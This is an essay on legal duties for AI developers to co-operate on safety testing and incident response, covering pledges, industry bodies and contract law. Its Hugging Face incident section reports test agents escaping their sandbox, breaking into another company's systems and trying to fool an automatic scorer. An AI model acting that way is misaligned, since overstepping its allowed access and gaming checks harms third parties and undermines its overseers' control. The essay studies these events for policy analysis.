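# Enforceable duties to co-operate among AI developers on safety testing and incident response

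## What a duty to co-operate would ask of AI developers

A duty to co-operate is a legal obligation to work with another party towards a stated goal. States owe such duties to one another over shared rivers and seas, and in some industries competing companies owe them too. Whether the law could impose a similar duty on AI developers is a newer question. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (statutes define them by computing power, revenue or both). The duty would cover safety testing and incident response. In safety testing, a developer tries to learn whether a model could do serious harm or escape human control. Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating and repairing a harmful event that an AI system causes or takes part in.

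A duty to co-operate raises three separate questions: whether the law allows rivals to co-operate, whether it requires them to, and who can do what if one of them refuses. A company may be free to give its test results to a competitor without being obliged to. It may also have a legal obligation that nobody is in a position to enforce.

### What developers would share

Test methods are the least sensitive item. They consist of the tasks, the scoring rules and the settings under which a developer runs them. Many tasks are already public, but the settings often are not. In ExploitGym, for instance, a test built by outside security experts, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps) tries to find and exploit flaws in software. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that companies can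 use the test's standard prompts or write their own, and that OpenAI had not published the prompt it used. A rival would need that prompt to repeat the test.

Test results give away more, since they show competitors how capable an unreleased model is and where it fails. Access to the model itself reveals even more. In cross-testing, one developer runs safety tests on another's model, and it may need a version without the usual filters to learn the model's full abilities. OpenAI switches off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products when it tests its own models for hacking ability.

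Developers could also warn one another of weaknesses they may share. The same prompt may defeat the safeguards of two models with similar training, and two companies that isolate their tests with the same third-party software are exposed to the same flaws in it. Finally, a developer dealing with an incident may need help from engineers who can read a model's logs, or generous access to a model that can sort through them.

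### The six parts of an enforceable duty

A general promise to share such things gives nobody a right to them. For that, a rule has to settle six points. Take, as an illustration, a rule that developers must warn each other of flaws in software they all use for testing:

1. Who owes the duty. The rule might bind every company above a threshold of computing power, or only the companies that signed a contract.
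2. To whom they owe it. The candidates are other frontier developers, a public authority, or anyone whose systems the flaw exposes.
3. What act it requires. "Send a description of the flaw and any known repair" is an act that a judge can check; "co-operate on security" hardly is.
4. What triggers it, and by when. The drafter might allow 48 hours from discovery, and must then say whether the clock starts when the company knows of the flaw or when it ought to have known.
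5. Who decides whether a company has broken it: a court, a regulator, an arbitrator or an industry panel.
6. What follows from a breach, such as a fine, damages, an order to hand over the information or exclusion from a shared scheme.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI adopted an internal rule that specifies an act, a trigger and a deadline. The most severe alerts about a model's behaviour now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. But the rule falls short of an enforceable duty, because OpenAI has no obligation to anyone outside the company to follow it, and no outsider decides whether staff have done so.

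A duty to co-operate can be horizontal or vertical. A developer owes a horizontal duty to other developers, for example to tell them of a prompt that defeats safeguards across the industry. It owes a vertical duty to a public authority, for example to report to a regulator that a model has left its test environment. The same event can give rise to both duties, and performing one does not discharge the other. If the regulator keeps the report confidential, a rival running the same software learns nothing from it.

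The third point also involves a choice between requiring effort and requiring an outcome. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort, and a developer can meet it even if the aim fails. Helping another company to contain an escaped agent fits this type, because no helper can promise that containment will work. Judges measure the effort by due diligence, a standard of care that rises with the risk and with the party's means, so a company with a large security staff would have to do more than a start-up. An obligation of result requires a stated outcome. A developer that must deliver its test results to the others by 1 March is in breach if they have not arrived by then, however hard it tried.

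Obligations of result are easier to enforce than obligations of conduct. They suit acts within a company's control, such as sending a document or opening an account for an outside tester. Where the outcome depends on outside events, the duty has to be one of conduct, which leaves room for dispute about how much effort was enough.

### Why developers may share too little

The case for a legal duty rests on the assumption that developers, left alone, would share less than would be good for all of them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described this problem early, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. They argued that careful development costs money, takes time, and may mean releasing a slower or more limited product or giving up a profitable system altogether. Delay hurts most where the first company to market gains a lasting advantage.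 Customers, courts and regulators normally push companies towards safety, but they expected this pressure to be weaker in AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Even a company that wants a safer industry may find that its own caution mainly helps its rivals.

Askell and colleagues used "co-operation" to mean developing responsibly on the understanding that others will do likewise, which is closer to mutual restraint than to mutual help. Their reasoning also applies to sharing, as some invented figures show. Suppose that five developers each discover a different weakness that affects them all. A developer that warns the others loses 10, in engineering time, delay and embarrassment, and spares each of the other four a loss of 5. If all five warn the others, each loses 10 but avoids losses of 20, and so ends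 10 better off. Yet each developer saves 10 by keeping quiet, whatever the others do. If they all keep quiet for this reason, nobody receives a warning and the gain disappears. These figures leave out the benefit to the public from the repairs.

Five conditions make it likelier that companies escape this trap, according to the 2019 paper:

- the developers trust each other;
- they gain a great deal if all co-operate;
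- a company that co-operates alone loses little;
- a company that exploits the others' co-operation gains little;
- everyone loses heavily if nobody co-operates.

A legal duty would mainly make it less risky to share first, because rivals would be bound too, and less profitable to hold back, because companies that did so would face a penalty. It would do less to build trust, and companies that share only because they must may send the minimum their lawyers approve.

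The argument explicitly assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. In many markets, later entrants do better because they learn from the leader's mistakes. Delay does little harm in those markets, so the pressure to cut corners weakens. But delay is only one drawback of sharing. Even where speed doesn't matter, a company that reports its own failure gives critics, customers and prosecutors material to use against it.

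### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers publish models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model were involved, and the research model did most of the damage. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

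| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in OpenAI's research environment gain internet access they should not have | An OpenAI team notices instances of it around this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | OpenAI's responders trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a piece of third-party software in the test environment; it makes repairs and resumes testing | OpenAI reports the flaw to the vendor, JFrog, on 6 July |
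| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw | OpenAI does not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion without knowing its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly | Law enforcement has a report from Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | Neither company sees the connection |
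| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down its ExploitGym runs | OpenAI still sees no connection |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asks Hugging Face to replace them | Both companies recognise a single incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half of the evidence, and they made the discovery of 20 July almost by accident. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

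Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker between 9 and 13 July. According to its summary, reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content the attacker reached consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI's account also lists production credentials and four private code repositories.

Several investigations followed. OpenAI ran its own, and the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and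 unusually high usage limits on its models, and it kept the right to redact non-public information from what they published. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of these had joined the attack.

Those transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face, working from the traces left on the attacker's side, had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A victim cannot establish this motive alone. However, the review did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the dates on which OpenAI learned of each event come largely from OpenAI itself.

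Public authorities have had a harder time getting information. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and for unfair business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted summaries. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint also contrasts 27 publicly reported losses of control with more than 80 that OpenAI had described to investigators. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told reporters that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The dispute concerns a developer's dealings with the state rather than with other developers, and whether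 AI law required OpenAI to report the incident is a separate question.

### Where another developer could have helped

Other developers could not have prevented much of what went wrong before 11 July. OpenAI's staff had the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. OpenAI already knew how to monitor its models' written reasoning, but did so mostly on internal coding work and much less on research tests. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The flaw that the agents exploited from 8 July was previously unknown, so no other developer could have been expected to warn of it. During the break-in, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, so a duty to notify triggered by actual knowledge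 would not have applied.

An earlier warning from OpenAI looks more promising. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July. A horizontal duty would have required it to tell other developers using the same software too, and could have covered the agents' behaviour as well as the flaw. It is doubtful that this would have protected Hugging Face. An agent had used an exposed Hugging Face credential as early as 13 May, and other agents used several on 26 May. A warning that month might have led Hugging Face to search for other exposed credentials, but OpenAI has found no evidence linking the activity of 26 May to the July attack.

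Help with the forensic work would more certainly have been useful. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff turned to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. They finished in hours what would normally take days, and kept the stolen credentials on their own machines. So the refusal delayed Hugging Face somewhat and perhaps did little other harm. A victim without the hardware to run a large model would have been worse off. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for security work, which it did only after the two companies had connected.

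The clearest loss came between 16 and 20 July. If the victim had been required to circulate the technical traces of the attack, and frontier developers to search their records for a match, they might have found the connection by 17 July, when the two companies were already in contact. OpenAI's report does not make clear when Hugging Face first saw the server name. The break-in was over by 17 July, but on 19 July agents in OpenAI's tests seized control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Two days' notice might have been enough to stop the runs before that.

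Such a duty would be hard to draft. Hugging Face is a platform and not obviously a frontier developer, so a rule confined to frontier developers could have left out the company that most needed the warning. Choosing what triggers the duty is also difficult. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the event mainly as a security issue and only later as misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developer did not intend. A duty triggered by a security incident would have applied by 5 July, when OpenAI's responders formally opened one, while a duty triggered by unauthorised model behaviour could have applied from May.

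## Voluntary pledges and industry bodies

Most co-operation between AI developers rests on voluntary promises to one another, to governments and to the public. Companies may keep such promises for years, but whether a promise is enforceable depends on what others can do if a company stops keeping it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers' main standing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement on sharing information about three subjects:

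- flaws that let people misuse a model, such as prompts that defeat its safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it;
- capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm.

Members make this promise to one another, and it covers warnings that a developer might otherwise keep to itself. But the Forum described the agreement as a way to "facilitate" sharing, which suggests that sharing is optional. The Forum has announced no fine, no arbitrator and no right for one member to demand another's findings. A member that withheld a discovery would probably still lose some of the others' trust and receive less information from them. Worries about antitrust law may also discourage members from sharing.

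xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign, and neither did Hugging Face. Suppose that OpenAI had warned every member on 6 July 2026 about the flaw in JFrog's software. The agreement would still have given it no reason to warn the platform that its agents attacked five days later.

### Testing by rivals and by governments

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used tests it had built for its own models. Each also relaxed some of its models' filters so that the other's tests could run to the end.

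Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025) reports that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user contradicted them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to defeat their safeguards. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong.

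So each company learned about weaknesses in its own products from a competitor, which is the main argument for cross-testing. But all six models were already on sale, so no finding could have delayed a release. The companies also chose the models and tests themselves. Both warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, because each knew its own models far better than the other's.

Either company could also have withdrawn from the tests. Soon after them, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Even so, a tester whose access depends on a rival's goodwill has reason to soften its criticism. In September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that competing laboratories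 test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That would fill the largest gap in the 2025 exercise, but the proposal was not binding.

Developers also let governments test their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026)). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). He also told agencies to create a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities, through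 which one developer's discovery might reach the others.

These arrangements are between individual companies and government, and a company that submits nothing breaks no rule. The British approach is similar. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models in partnership with their developers. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by the institute, states that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements. It hopes to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

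### How far companies kept earlier pledges

Researchers have scored two earlier sets of pledges. In July 2023 seven companies accepted eight commitments at the White House, including one to share information about risks with other companies and with governments. The Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* described the commitments as a critical step towards responsible AI. Nine more companies joined later.

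Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Because the researchers counted only public evidence, actual conduct may be better than the scores suggest. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it would also have scored zero.

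At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. The criteria were demanding, since even a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified the level of capability at which the company would pause development, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its promise to stop. The researchers graded the frameworks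 and did not assess whether companies followed them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. In August, TIME reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) that a group of British parliamentarians had written an open letter accusing the company of violating its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. As is usual when a company is accused of breaking a voluntary pledge, nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

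### The White House Accord

The most prominent pledge of 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

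The text fits on one page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that problems get fixed.
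3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

All four layers operate inside a single company or between the company and an auditor it chooses. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Their only promise of joint action was to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices. They did not promise to test one another's models, warn one another of flaws or help in an emergency. This may be why Meta could sign. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected industry-wide co-ordination on safety standards earlier that month, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

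The Accord names the companies that have duties and describes what they must do, but the other parts of the six-part test for an enforceable duty are weak or missing. The companies say the controls should give their customers and the public confidence, but neither group gains any rights. The companies named no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so the results of their six audits may not be comparable. Each company's own board committee decides whether the company has complied, and there is no sanction if it has not. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

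The signatories left out deadlines too, and added some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) carries the White House's wording:

| Step | Date | How the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| Form the internal team and hire the external auditor | 31 December 2026 | the companies "agreed" |
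| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | the companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | the signatories "committed" |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | the companies "will aim" |

Because the commitments have dates, outsiders can at least see whether a company has hired its auditor on time. The wording is weakest for the only step in which anyone reviews compliance. A company that missed the deadline would face bad press and White House disapproval, which may matter a good deal to a business that sells to the government, but no court could order it to hold the meeting.

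### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States create an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was developing the idea with Google and Anthropic (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). By 25 September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

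The companies first wanted government oversight. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) relays a report that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller Chinese account of the same report, 李 (2026) adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

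According to 李, SAFA's main tasks would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what developers' existing voluntary pledges require in practice, and certify auditors. The reporting rules come closest to a duty to co-operate in incident response, but how close depends largely on whether reports would go to SAFA alone or also to the other members. The founders had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, how it would divide the work with CAISI, or who could join. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download.

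SAFA does not appear to have opened by early December 2026, and the companies have apparently announced no launch. According to the original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the companies hoped to open it at the end of the year or in early 2027. Some later reports made the plan sound more settled than it was. According to one, the companies were already approaching Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to run the body, but 李 notes that they had not yet formally contacted everyone on their list of candidates.

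One model for an AI industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US stockbrokers. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and applies rules for its members. FINRA can inspect a firm's books, demand testimony, impose fines and bar people from the profession. These powers rest on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as Congress amended it in 1938 and later. With narrow exceptions, the Act requires firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to a registered association. FINRA is the only such association for ordinary brokers, so a firm that resigns to escape a fine generally has to give up that business.

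The statute also puts FINRA under a public supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm under a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought the firm was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body may not put a company out of business on its own authority.

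Unlike FINRA, SAFA would have no compulsory membership and no supervisor. The companies have not said what enforcement powers they would give it. They could agree by contract to pay fines, but a member that disliked a ruling could leave and keep training models. SAFA would therefore resemble FINRA in who writes the rules and who pays, but would lack the compulsion that makes brokers obey FINRA.

A private body of this kind may also disadvantage developers outside it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint has some merit, because if large customers came to insist on SAFA's approval, three companies would have set a condition for their competitors to enter the market without any public authority checking it. Compulsory membership would make that problem worse unless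 the body also had a supervisor.

### Speed and expertise

The clearest advantage of voluntary arrangements is speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling on the industry to slow down. Within three weeks six companies had signed the Accord, and within three months they had dates for hiring auditors. Legislatures rarely move that fast, and model capabilities change between the drafting of a bill and its first deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without a statute requiring it, and they could use whichever tests seemed most informative at the time.

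The other advantage is expertise. Hassabis argued that a testing body needs industry money for first-rate technical staff and computing power, and people in the industry told reporters that CAISI lacks both the specialists and the budget to test the most complex models. These are interested parties, but few people outside the laboratories have run such tests. Rules that engineers have tried out are also easier to turn into law later. The Accord's signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to codify its measures. American electricity companies made a similar move from voluntary to binding reliability standards, but only after a large blackout. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions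 open.

Voluntary bodies work best when co-operation requires little sacrifice or benefits every member, as with a shared list of known attacks. They are least dependable when one company would have to give up something valuable while its rivals do not.

### How Anthropic withdrew a pledge

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the danger. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

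Anthropic justified its new policy by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear-cut than it had hoped, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a company could hardly achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

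Anthropic is applying the reasoning of Askell and colleagues to itself. That reasoning is persuasive as an account of incentives, but a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, when pausing would hurt the developer, and the revision removed the pledge in that case. The change was also lawful. Anthropic's board could amend the policy after consulting a trust that the company had set up to guard its public mission, and nobody outside had to agree. Some recent statutes penalise developers that break their own published frameworks, but a developer can avoid a breach by rewriting its framework first.

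Seven months later Anthropic made a new promise on its own. In his September essay Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each laboratory, common safety standards among frontier developers, and co-ordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first and offered evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). By comparison, the investigators OpenAI invited in after the Hugging Face attack spent six days in its offices.

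Either company can revoke this access as freely as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but outsiders would notice the revocation more easily. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether its safeguards had reached the point at which it ought to pause. An evaluator who loses a staff pass knows it the same day and can say so, unless a confidentiality agreement forbids it.

### When a broken promise is a deceptive statement

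The law can enforce these promises only indirectly, through bans on deceptive business practices. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces one such ban, Section 5 of the FTC Act. It must show that a company made a statement or omission that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that mattered to their choices, but it need not prove intent to deceive. A developer that advertised "independent testers examine every model before release" and then released a model without that testing could be liable, even though no law required it to hire the testers. State laws work in much the same way, and California's suit against OpenAI includes a claim of unfair business practices.

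Facebook's voluntary statements about privacy became an enforceable duty, but only after a settlement order and a second violation. The company told users that they could keep their information private, then allowed others to see it. In 2012 the FTC obtained a settlement order that required Facebook to run a privacy programme. Facebook broke the order and paid a penalty of 5 billion dollars in 2019, seven years after the first settlement.

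AI companies may face similar scrutiny. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that covers Anthropic and OpenAI (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The confirmation was not an accusation and did not establish that any company had broken a safety promise.

Deception law has large gaps as a way to make developers co-operate. It does not apply to a company that promised nothing, so lawyers have a reason to keep promises few and vague. For example, the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles presented to AI executives on 4 December 2026, include a statement so vague that it is hard to imagine conduct that would prove it false: developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026)).

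A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did, and mislead nobody afterwards. There is a limited exception when people have already handed something over in reliance on the old terms. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had collected customers' data under one privacy policy and then applied a looser one to the same data. A rival that had shared its own test results because it expected others back would be in a similar position, but it is not a consumer, and private parties cannot sue under section 5. Federal law lets a business sue a competitor over false advertising that costs it sales, but that would not get it the missing test results.

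The remedy is also a poor fit. The FTC can order a company to stop misleading people and can sometimes require a compliance programme, as it did with Facebook. But in the simplest case, a developer that had promised to share its safety findings could obey the order by deleting the promise from its website.

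## Contracts between developers

A contract might get a developer the test results that a rival had promised it, which deception law would not do. If two developers exchange binding promises to test each other's models, either can sue the other for breach. Contract law lets competitors do this, although competition law limits what they may agree to. English and American courts normally enforce a promise only if the other side gives something in return, and here each developer would give its promise in return for the other's. The harder task is to write a promise that a judge can apply and that is worth suing over.

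### Agreements to negotiate

A court cannot enforce a promise if it cannot tell what the promise requires. Developers would struggle to specify their testing duties because the tests for next year's models do not exist yet. They would be tempted to sign a contract now and promise to settle the details later.

English law offers little basis for enforcing promises to negotiate in good faith. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992). Mr and Mrs Miles agreed in principle to sell their business to the Walford brothers for £2 million, on the understanding that nothing was binding until both sides signed a formal contract. Mr Miles also promised to stop dealing with other buyers if the Walfords' bank confirmed that it would finance the purchase. The bank confirmed, but the couple sold to someone else. The Walfords argued that Mr Miles had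 been obliged to go on negotiating in good faith, and claimed the difference between the agreed price and the roughly £3 million they believed the business was worth. The House of Lords rejected the claim, leaving them with only £700 for wasted expenses.

Lord Ackner, with whom the other judges agreed, thought a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Negotiators may walk out, or threaten to, in the hope of a better offer. He also doubted that a court could tell whether someone had a proper reason for leaving. He accepted that a promise not to negotiate with anyone else is enforceable if it lasts for a fixed period, but Mr Miles's promise had no end date, so it failed too.

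Later English judges have been more open to enforcing promises to negotiate. *Enforcing agreements* (Tompkinson and Bueno, 2009) describes a tension between *Walford* and several Court of Appeal decisions that distinguished it. In one of them, *Petromec v Petrobras* (2005), the court suggested that a promise to negotiate specified costs in good faith could be binding as part of a detailed contract the parties had already signed. In *Emirates Trading v Prime Mineral Exports* (2014), the High Court enforced a duty to try to settle a dispute by friendly discussion for four weeks before arbitration. A promise by two developers to "negotiate a testing protocol in good faith" would therefore probably be unenforceable in England on its own, but would have a better chance of being enforced within a signed agreement with a time limit.

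American courts start from a more favourable position. In *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co*, Judge Leval (1987) considered a letter committing an insurer to lend a newspaper company $76 million for 14 years at 15.25%. Interest rates then fell, and the borrower refused to go ahead unless the lender accepted an accounting condition that was not in the letter. The judge held the borrower liable and distinguished two kinds of preliminary agreement. In what American courts now call a Type I agreement, the parties have settled everything and merely plan to write a more formal document. In a Type II agreement, they have settled the main terms and bind themselves to negotiate the rest in good faith. A party to a Type II agreement may not insist on terms that contradict what it has already accepted, though honest disagreement over the open points can still end the talks.

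Two developers might use a Type II agreement to settle which models they will test, for how many days and at whose expense, while leaving the choice of tests open. A developer that later demanded payment for access would breach the agreement. The damages the other developer could recover vary by state. New York generally limits them to reliance damages, the money that developer wasted on the negotiation. Delaware, where many American technology companies are incorporated, has allowed larger recoveries.

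### SIGA v PharmAthene

The Delaware case concerned a smallpox drug. In late 2005 SIGA Technologies owned a promising antiviral, ST-246, but was running out of money and had never brought a drug to market. It turned to PharmAthene, another company working on defences against biological weapons. Justice Seitz (2015) recounts in *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc.* that their negotiators completed a term sheet for a licence in January 2006. PharmAthene would get exclusive worldwide rights to the drug. SIGA would get $6 million in licence fees, up to $10 million as the drug reached milestones, royalties of 8% to 12% on sales, and half of any margin above 20% on sales to the US government.

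The term sheet had the footer "Non Binding Terms", but the companies attached it to two binding contracts. Under the first, signed in March, PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million. The second was a merger agreement in June. Both contracts obliged the companies to negotiate a licence in good faith in accordance with the term sheet if the merger fell through.

The day after signing the merger agreement with PharmAthene, SIGA learned of a $5.4 million government grant. Its finance chief wrote to a colleague that "it is a damn shame we had to merge". By the end of September SIGA also had good trial results and a further $16.5 million contract. In October, after the merger deadline had passed, its board ended the deal. SIGA then proposed a jointly owned company in place of the licence. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2013), the draft asked for $100 million upfront instead of $6 million,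 and milestone payments of $235 million instead of $10 million. PharmAthene was willing to consider an equal split of profits. In December SIGA's lawyer replied that if PharmAthene insisted the term sheet was binding, the two sides had "nothing more to talk about", and PharmAthene sued.

The trial court found in 2011 that SIGA had acted in bad faith, and that the companies would otherwise have agreed a licence broadly on the original terms. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld those findings in 2013. As Sullivan & Cromwell explain, a party that proposes new terms is liable only if they differ substantially from the agreed ones and it proposes them in bad faith, which means conscious and dishonest wrongdoing, not just poor judgement. The Supreme Court also held, for the first time in Delaware, that if the parties would have reached agreement but for one side's bad faith, the other can recover expectation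 damages, which put it in the position it would have been in under the finished contract.

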